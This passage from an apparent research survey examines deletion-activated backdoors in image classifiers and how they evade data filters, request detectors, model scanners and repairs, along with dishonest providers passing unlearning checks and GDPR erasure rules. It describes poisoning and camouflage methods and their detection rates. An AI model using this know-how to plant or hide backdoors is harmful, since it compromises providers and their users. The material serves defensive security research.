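A method that removes a backdoor may not remove the influence of ordinary data. A typical poisoned sample conflicts with the retained data because it attaches the label "ship" to a picture that, apart from the trigger, looks like any other dog. Further training on the retained data may therefore be enough to weaken the backdoor. An ordinary picture of a dog is consistent with the retained dog pictures, so the same training does not push the model to forget it. If so, a backdoor test is too easy, and a low ASR overstates how well the method unlearns ordinary data.

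*UBA-Inf* offers some support for this. In its continual-training experiment, the ordinary backdoor faded as the model trained on clean data, even though nobody had tried to unlearn anything. An owner who ran an ineffective unlearning method over the same period might have wrongly concluded that the method removed the backdoor.

#### Evidence from ordinary pictures

In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the overlap between forgotten and retained data affects unlearning. They divided CIFAR-10 among clients, removed one client and let the others continue training, with no other unlearning step. The images in these experiments had no triggers.

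| How similar the clients' data are | Accuracy on forgotten pictures after further training | Accuracy on the same pictures after full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No classes in common | 0% | 0% |
| Very uneven mix of classes | 56.41% | 41.30% |
| Nearly the same mix | 99.60% | 77.76% |

Further training alone was enough to forget everything when there was no overlap, but it achieved almost nothing when overlap was nearly complete. This fits the objection, but the case without overlap is extreme because each client holds a single class. Overall test accuracy in that case was only 16% after further training and 14% after retraining. The case also involves missing rather than conflicting information, so it is at most an indirect guide to how a backdoor would behave.

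The middle row contains a complication. Wei and colleagues sorted the forgotten pictures by how much the model relied on having seen them, using the score

$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y) = P(\text{original model is right on } x) - P(\text{retrained model is right on } x).$$

A picture with a high score is usually an atypical one that the model can classify only because it was in the training data. With the very uneven mix, accuracy on the 5% of pictures with the highest scores was 92.79% after further training and 48.39% after retraining. So details can survive further training fairly well even when nothing in the retained data supports them. A backdoor might be more like such a detail than like a missing class, as the right-angle explanation by Pawelczyk and colleagues also suggests.

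#### The same method on two tests

FedOSD allows a more direct comparison because researchers have tested it on both backdoored and ordinary data. It nearly eliminated a backdoor in experiments by Pan and colleagues. Wei and colleagues later used it to unlearn one of ten clients that held equal shares of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Their own method, FedMemPrune, resets the parameters that matter least to the remaining clients and then trains the model further.

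| Method | Accuracy on the most memorised 5% | Accuracy on all forgotten pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 12.80% | 90.31% | 74.79% |
| FedMemPrune | 20.27% | 90.56% | 74.97% |
| FedOSD | 66.80% | 94.51% | 70.39% |
| FedRecovery | 73.87% | 95.55% | 70.81% |

FedOSD is only 4.2 points from the retrained model on all the forgotten pictures together, but 54 points from it on the most memorised ones. A reader who knew only its attack success rate (ASR) of 1.6% in the backdoor experiments would have expected a much smaller gap on those pictures. The two studies used different data distributions and training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

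The gap may also be somewhat exaggerated. Wei and colleagues calculate the scores with three retrained models, and by definition the most memorised pictures are those that these models tend to get wrong. If the same three models also supply the 12.80%, as seems likely, a newly retrained model would probably do better on those pictures. Using separate models for sorting and for comparison would settle this, though it would be surprising if doing so eliminated the 54-point gap.

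A low ASR also can't rule out excessive forgetting, because the reference model's ASR is already close to zero and a method that forgets far too much still gets a nearly perfect result. By contrast, the reference accuracy on ordinary pictures in this table is about 90%, and a method can end up above or below it.

#### What a surviving backdoor still proves

A backdoor that survives unlearning is still evidence that the poison's influence was not fully removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues reason that ideal unlearning would leave no effect of the poison. Their argument requires a complete forget set and a reference model with a low ASR, but it applies whether poison is easy or hard to forget.

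A high ASR can therefore show that a method has failed, but a low ASR shows only that this trigger no longer works. If poisoned samples are easier to forget than ordinary ones, a method that fails on them probably fails on ordinary deletion requests too. If they are harder to forget, the failure is weaker evidence about ordinary requests, though it still shows that the poison remains.

Gaussian poisoning avoids part of the objection. The noisy pictures keep their correct labels and the noise has no common pattern, so they hardly conflict with the retained data. Gradient descent generally failed to remove the traces of this noise from ResNet-18, although it handled indiscriminate poison well. A researcher could report ASR and the Gaussian poisoning result for the same unlearned model, together with accuracy on the most memorised ordinary pictures. Good results on all three would be much stronger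 evidence of unlearning than a low ASR alone.

### Providers who pass the check dishonestly

The verification test of Sommer and colleagues is meant to catch a provider who ignores deletion requests. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) examines whether a dishonest provider can evade it, using a trigger on 2% of the test pictures and a different, unused trigger on another 2%. The test was highly effective for models that had trained on the backdoored data, so a provider who does nothing is likely to be caught.

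A provider can retrain dishonestly and still pass the backdoor test. In the paper's retraining-based strategy, the model never trains directly on the user's partly backdoored records, so it never learns the trigger. Few of the user's queries succeed, and she concludes that her data are gone. However, the provider has not carried out the deletion as agreed and may still draw on the records indirectly. The test cannot detect this because it measures only whether the model responds to the trigger.

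How much this harms the user depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to stop the model from memorising her pictures, a model that never trained on them directly may come fairly close to that. If she wanted the provider to stop benefiting from her data in any way, the deletion has failed and she has no way to know.

For their check, Sommer and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot tell which user is sending a query, and they suggest anonymous communication to hide the user's identity. They limit their claim to one model and do not try to verify that the provider has erased the stored files. A provider could pass the test and then train its next model on the same files, so a user who wanted lasting assurance would have to repeat her queries after every update.

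## Tests of defences and evidence from deployed services

A provider can defend against a deletion-activated backdoor when it receives data, when someone asks to delete data, and before it deploys the changed model. Most tests of these defences come from researchers who designed an attack and wanted to show that it evades them, so the tests cover how defences fail in more detail than how they burden honest users.

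### Screening contributed data

Huang and colleagues ran three filters on training sets that contained their *UBA-Inf* samples. Spectre flags samples that produce outlier values inside the network. ABL sets aside samples that the model learns unusually fast, and D-BR flags samples whose internal values shift unusually far when the picture is slightly transformed. All three rely on traces that a working backdoor leaves during training, and camouflage weakens those traces.

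The filters caught between about half and almost all of the poisoned samples when there was no camouflage. With camouflage, Spectre and ABL caught about 10%, and D-BR caught at most about 30%, on the GTSRB dataset. The remaining poison was enough for the attack to work. With filters such as Spectre and D-BR in place, ASR rose from around 20% before the deletion to over 85% after it.

A provider could run the filters again after deleting the camouflage. The remaining poison would then be without camouflage, as in an ordinary backdoor attack, which the same filters detected much better. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

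They also do not report how many clean pictures the filters discarded. They set ABL to isolate 10% of the training data, or 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The attacker contributed only 800 pictures in the main CIFAR-10 test, so at least 4,200 of the isolated pictures would have been clean.

Checking for wrong labels takes fewer resources, but it cannot find the correctly labelled poison that Zhao and colleagues use. They did not test their attack against filters for training data.

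### Matching requests to training records

A provider can keep a table of hashes, one for each training record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel of an image changes. When someone asks to delete a record, the provider computes its hash and refuses the request if the hash is not in the table. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the developer prepares the table before handing over the model, so the provider can check requests without keeping the original data.

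Record matching stops attacks that rely on requests to unlearn altered data. Huang and colleagues credit the idea to *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023), which studies an attacker who perturbs pictures before requesting their deletion, so that an approximate unlearning method removes too much. Record matching would also stop UNCLEAN if the clean pictures in its requests had never been in the training set.

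Checking that a record was in the training data cannot stop an attacker from deleting camouflage records, because the attacker submitted them and the provider trained on them. Huang and colleagues make this point about *UBA-Inf*. In the federated attack by Lu and colleagues, every deleted sample was also used in training. Checking that the requester owns the record does not help either, because the attacker owns it.

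Some attacks pass the check without any backdoor. Ma and colleagues use dataset condensation, which packs the information in many pictures into a few artificial ones. The attacker contributes these pictures, which improve the model, and later withdraws them unaltered. They report that unlearning no more than 1% of the training data in this way lowered accuracy by up to 50%. Automatic poison detectors labelled the pictures benign.

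*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies models that learn from graphs, where a deletion request can name only existing nodes or edges. An attacker therefore cannot submit an altered record for deletion, but the paper describes an attack in which the attacker injects nodes and later has them unlearned.

Hash matching could also reject legitimate requests. Someone who has cropped a photograph or saved it in another format no longer has a file with the right hash, and someone who appears in a stranger's photograph may never have had the file. None of these papers measures how often this would happen. Ma and colleagues mention proposals that let users identify a record by its index instead of uploading it. This would work even if the user's copy has changed, and it stops attackers from submitting altered files, but it doesn't prevent camouflage attacks.

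### Scoring the records in a request

Zhang and colleagues propose two detectors for camouflage, both of which work before the provider changes the model. The model-uncertainty detector assumes that poison and camouflage pull the model in opposite directions, so it never becomes fully confident about the camouflage. For each record in the request, the provider computes the Gini impurity,

$$1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2,$$

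where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. A model that is 99% sure of one of two classes has an impurity of about 0.02, and one that is evenly split has 0.5. The provider refuses records above a chosen threshold.

The other detector, sub-model similarity, requires SISA's separate sub-models. It computes the standard deviation of the probabilities that the sub-models give to the record's correct label. Zhang and colleagues expect these probabilities to be similar for an ordinary picture of a dog, but to differ if the picture contains a trigger that appeared with the label "dog" in only one sub-model's training data.

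They measured both with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen camouflage sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the general trigger before any deletion:

| Data set | Uncertainty, one model | Uncertainty, 5 shards | Similarity, 5 shards | Similarity, 9 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
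| Fashion-MNIST | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| GTSRB | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.755 |

As described earlier, sharding increases the resources the attack needs, but it also makes the attacker's requests harder to recognise. The uncertainty detector did better against the version of the attack that targets a single picture. In 12 of the 20 tests without sharding, its AUROC was 1. On MNIST, its AUROC rose from 0.836 at the start of the deletions to 0.962 after 80% of the camouflage had been deleted.

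A provider cannot tell from AUROC alone how many legitimate requests it would have to refuse. If the scores of legitimate and camouflage records followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 would mean that refusing 10% of legitimate records catches about 55% of the camouflage, and that refusing 1% catches about 18%. If one in every 1,000 records submitted for deletion were camouflage, the 10% setting would catch about 55 of the 100 malicious records in a batch of 100,000 and wrongly refuse 9,990 legitimate ones.

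Judging all of a user's records together would probably give a clearer signal than judging each one alone. But it might also flag honest users whose pictures make the model uncertain only because the pictures are unusual.

#### The retest with *UBA-Inf*

Huang and colleagues tested both detectors on their own attack. For the uncertainty detector, they chose a threshold at which it rejects 10% of clean requests. The table gives ASR after full retraining without the records that passed the check.

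| Data set | *UBA-Inf*, no check | *UBA-Inf*, with check | BAU, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 73.20% | 42.34% |
| MNIST | 100% | 90.21% | 90.14% |
| GTSRB | 99.89% | 86.92% | 72.46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 92.26% | 81.38% | 62.21% |

The MNIST figure for BAU is uninformative because BAU's camouflage did not work in that test. On the other data sets, the detector weakened BAU more than *UBA-Inf* but did not stop either attack. Huang and colleagues write that their attack still exceeds 80% ASR in most cases, but it did so in six of twelve cases when the results for PUMA and the first-order update are included.

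The CIFAR-10 result also suggests roughly how much camouflage the detector caught. In the earlier partial-deletion test, removing 80% of the camouflage gave an ASR of 70.59%, close to the 73.20% here. The detector therefore seems to have refused slightly less than a fifth of the requests to delete camouflage and a tenth of the requests to delete clean records, which is not much better than refusing at random.

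Sub-model similarity had more varied results. With three shards, it reduced ASR from 100% to 23.00% on MNIST and from 100% to 1.68% on GTSRB, but only from 99.98% to 92.09% on CIFAR-10. With five shards, ASR was 59.86% on MNIST and 55.40% on GTSRB. Huang and colleagues do not state what share of legitimate requests the detector refused in these tests. The 1.68% on GTSRB is odd, because ASR in the main GTSRB test was 23.31% before any deletion, and a detector that refused every request should leave ASR at that level.

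They also considered a check that compares the gradient of each record in a request with typical gradients for its class and drops records that differ too much. They argue that this check fails because camouflage and clean samples are completely mixed in a plot of the gradients. But the plot reduces the gradients to two dimensions, so it could hide a difference that a detector using the full gradients would find.

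A detector of this kind works only if the request contains something unusual. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* points out that filtering is much less useful when the data to be forgotten are legitimate, as in the attack it presents.

### Why a clean scan expires

A model scanner looks for a backdoor in the finished model without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that both groups used, asks for each class $t$ how small a patch would make the model assign any picture to that class. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which marks where the pattern goes, that minimise

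$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,\; t),\, \theta\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search prefers a small mask. If a four-by-four square is enough for "ship" but every other class needs a patch over half the picture, "ship" is suspicious. The scanner expresses this as an anomaly index,

$$a_t = \frac{s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(s)},$$

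where $s_t$ is the size of the mask for class $t$ and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Huang and colleagues treat a value below −2 as a sign of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report the index without its sign, so their threshold is 2.

In a model with good camouflage, the white square hardly changes any answers, so there is no small patch for the search to find. The scanner may be right about that model, but its result does not apply to the model after the deletion.

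#### Scans before the deletion

Zhang and colleagues found an average anomaly index of only 1.062 before the deletion. They also tested Randomized Channel Shuffling, which shuffles the order of a network's filters and measures how the network's output changes. Its AUROC averaged 0.469, about the same as random guessing.

When Huang and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and camouflage samples on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor in only two of 25 combinations. In their main comparison, the Neural Cleanse index was −4.82 for an ordinary backdoor, −2.76 for BAU and −0.75 for *UBA-Inf*. BAU therefore did not escape detection, although it had in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. BAU's camouflage also worked less well in Huang and colleagues' reimplementation.

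AEVA, another scanner they tried, was a weak test of the camouflage because it missed even the ordinary backdoor on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, according to the plotted values.

#### Scans after the deletion

After the deletion, Neural Cleanse detected the *UBA-Inf* backdoor with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 whichever unlearning method the provider used, with an index of −4.1 or lower. AEVA and a third scanner, Pixel-Backdoor, detected it only after full retraining. Both missed it after approximate unlearning, although it still worked on about 80% of triggered pictures.

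Huang and colleagues then replaced the patch with Narcissus, a clean-label trigger, and no scanner detected the backdoor, even after the deletion. They do not report scanning a Narcissus backdoor without camouflage. If the scanners would also miss that backdoor, the attacker would not need camouflage to evade them, though camouflage would still keep the trigger from working before the deletion.

Zhang and colleagues agree that most existing defences still work against BAU if the provider applies them after every request. They object to the computation this requires, since their attacker deletes camouflage in ten batches and each would require a new scan. Neither group gives running times. If the provider fully retrains after each batch, a scan might add relatively little computation. It would add proportionally more to a fast approximate unlearning method. The provider could reduce the computation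 by collecting requests and scanning once before the new model goes into use.

False alarms are another problem. Both groups report the index for the target class, but a real provider does not know which class that is and has to check all of them. If the values for clean classes followed a bell curve, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling below −2. A clean model would then trigger at least one alarm about 21% of the time with ten classes, 63% with the 43 classes of GTSRB and 99% with the 200 of Tiny-ImageNet.

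A provider who scans only after deletions would miss the revocable backdoor of Song and colleagues, which works from the start until the attacker has it removed. Detecting it requires a scan before the deletion as well.

### Repairing the model

A provider can also try to remove a possible backdoor without first detecting it. Huang and colleagues tested three methods before and after the deletion: fine-tuning on clean data; fine-pruning, which removes neurons rarely active on clean pictures; and neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, with PUMA as the unlearning method.

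| Repair | Patch, repaired before deletion | Same model after deletion | Patch, repaired after deletion | Narcissus, repaired after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.94% | 80.44% | 80.44% | 97.84% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.18% | 80.44% | 11.63% | 53.38% |
| Fine-pruning | 5.00% | 72.68% | 5.25% | 51.96% |
| NAD | 14.87% | 70.60% | 8.02% | 55.46% |

Repairing the model before the deletion achieved little, because the deletion still activated the backdoor. Exact unlearning would undo the repair entirely, because the provider retrains on data that still contain the poison. Repair before the deletion did help somewhat on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR after the deletion was about 40% to 45%, compared with 71.72% without repair.

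The same methods nearly eliminated the patch backdoor when the provider used them after the deletion. After PUMA, they also raised benign accuracy from 89.50% to between 90.71% and 91.88% by undoing some of the damage from unlearning. After full retraining, they reduced ASR from 100% to about 10% or less and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points. A provider with clean data therefore has an effective defence against this trigger, with little or no loss of accuracy, although the conclusion of *UBA-Inf* stresses the attack's resistance to defences.

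Narcissus is harder to remove. After full retraining, it still worked on 83.50% to 90.45% of pictures following repair.

Zhao and colleagues tested fine-pruning in July 2026 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, using the first-order update. Before the deletion, ASR stayed low however many neurons they pruned, but the backdoor was dormant then, so this is little evidence of whether pruning works. After the deletion, ASR stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell clearly only when they removed so many neurons that benign accuracy also dropped substantially. They plot these results without giving exact values.

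Their description mentions only pruning, but fine-pruning usually also includes fine-tuning the network afterwards. Leaving that step out could make the defence look weaker, since fine-tuning alone was enough to defeat the patch trigger in Huang and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning may not have helped much here, though, because Zhao and colleagues' trigger is a faint, computed pattern, perhaps more like Narcissus than a patch.

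### Checking inputs while the model is in use

STRIP inspects each picture that a user sends to the model. It blends the picture with $N$ clean ones and computes the average entropy of the model's answers,

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_c(x_n) \log_2 p_c(x_n),$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th blend. An ordinary picture of a dog usually becomes hard to recognise when blended with a truck, so the answers are uncertain and the entropy is high. A patch trigger often survives the blending, and the model keeps answering "ship" with confidence. STRIP therefore flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

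Zhao and colleagues found that before the deletion, the entropies of clean and triggered pictures overlapped substantially on both data sets, as expected, since the trigger did not yet control the model's predictions. After the deletion, they still overlapped on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet-10 the triggered pictures moved towards higher entropy. This may be because blending destroys a faint trigger that covers the whole picture.

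On ImageNet-10, triggered pictures have higher entropy than clean ones. STRIP misses this difference because it flags only low entropy, but a provider who flagged unusual entropy in either direction might catch some of the attacks. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many clean inputs STRIP would reject, before or after the deletion.

### Deletion at Google, OpenAI and Meta

A deletion request can activate a backdoor only if it eventually changes a model. Huang and colleagues present such attacks as a realistic risk for cloud services and mention deletion features at Google, OpenAI and Meta. They cite the User Deletion API of Google Analytics, a product that measures website traffic; OpenAI's privacy request portal; and a news article on how to stop Meta from using personal data to train AI.

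These examples show that the companies accepted requests about users' data, but not that any of the three ran an unlearning method on a trained model. Judging by its title, the article on Meta is about keeping data out of training. Huang and colleagues consulted all three sources in February 2024, so those sources are also poor evidence of what the companies do in October 2026. Only current documentation from the companies or an outside audit could establish what a deletion request now does to their models.

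What the provider does after accepting a request determines whether the attack can work:

| Provider's response to the request | Effect on a camouflaged backdoor |
|---|---|
| Deletes the stored records only | None while the current model stays in use |
| Leaves the records out of the next full training run | The next model contains the active backdoor, if the poison is still in the data |
| Unlearns the records from the current model | The backdoor can become active at once |
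| Deletes everything from the account | The poison goes too, unless it came from another account |

A provider that never uses machine unlearning may therefore still be exposed. If it removes the camouflage from storage and trains its next model on the remaining data, this amounts to delayed full retraining. The attacker loses control over the timing, and the poison has to survive any changes to the data in the meantime.

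Ma and colleagues mention that over five years, Google Search received millions of requests to remove web addresses from its results. That shows strong demand for deletion, but removing a search result is different from machine unlearning. Huang and colleagues write that practical applications of SISA commonly use many more shards than they tested, but they do not name any of these applications.

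### What erasure law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for using them. There are exceptions, such as for legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, so Huang and colleagues go beyond its wording when they say that such rules let users revoke their data from learning models.

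The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining that data from it, by direct extraction or through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case. If a developer has processed data unlawfully, they may order corrective measures, including erasing the data set or the model itself.

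The legal test for machine unlearning concerns whether personal data can still be obtained from the model, while the technical test is whether the model matches one retrained without that data. The survey *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) concludes that unlearning is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right to be forgotten. A provider can comply in other ways, such as building a model on new data, and may also need to prove the deletion and audit for leaks.

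As adopted in 2016, the GDPR lets an organisation refuse requests that it can demonstrate are manifestly unfounded or excessive. A high Gini impurity alone would probably not demonstrate this, particularly from a detector that flags a tenth of honest records. The organisation may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. It normally has a month to respond, which leaves time to retrain a small model and scan it before release. Later guidance, amendments or court decisions could change how these rules apply.

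Much of the camouflage in the experiments would not fall under Article 17. A picture of a dog with a white square in the corner is usually not personal data, so a provider could refuse to delete it unless its own terms promise otherwise. Faces and medical records usually are personal data, but the right to erasure belongs to the person they describe, who may not be the person who uploaded them. The hospital in the example by Lu and colleagues had no such right over its patients' X-rays, although it might pass on requests from patients.

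The right to erasure also does not oblige a provider to keep the rest of an attacker's data, so a provider could respond to a suspicious request by removing everything from the same account. This would disadvantage honest users who wanted to withdraw only a few records and keep contributing the others.

### Reports of real attacks

Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and they describe no deletion-activated attack on a deployed service. Huang and colleagues refer to "factual cases" in which the influence of training data persists in a model, but the two works they cite are research papers on verifying unlearning and removing backdoors.

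These papers do not survey incidents, so an attack on a deployed service could have taken place without appearing in them. Checking for one would require searching incident databases, news reports and companies' own disclosures, and even a thorough search could miss a successful attack. A victim would see only some wrong classifications, perhaps long after the deletion, and might attribute them to ordinary error. The provider may also have erased the best evidence by deleting the camouflage at the attacker's request. Unless the provider kept a log of requests or a copy of the earlier model, an investigator would find what looks like an ordinary backdoor.

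There are also reasons to expect few such attacks. The attacker needs a service that trains on strangers' data, keeps the poisoned samples and later builds a model without the camouflage samples. If the service does not check for backdoors, an ordinary backdoor is simpler, since it works immediately and needs no deletion request.
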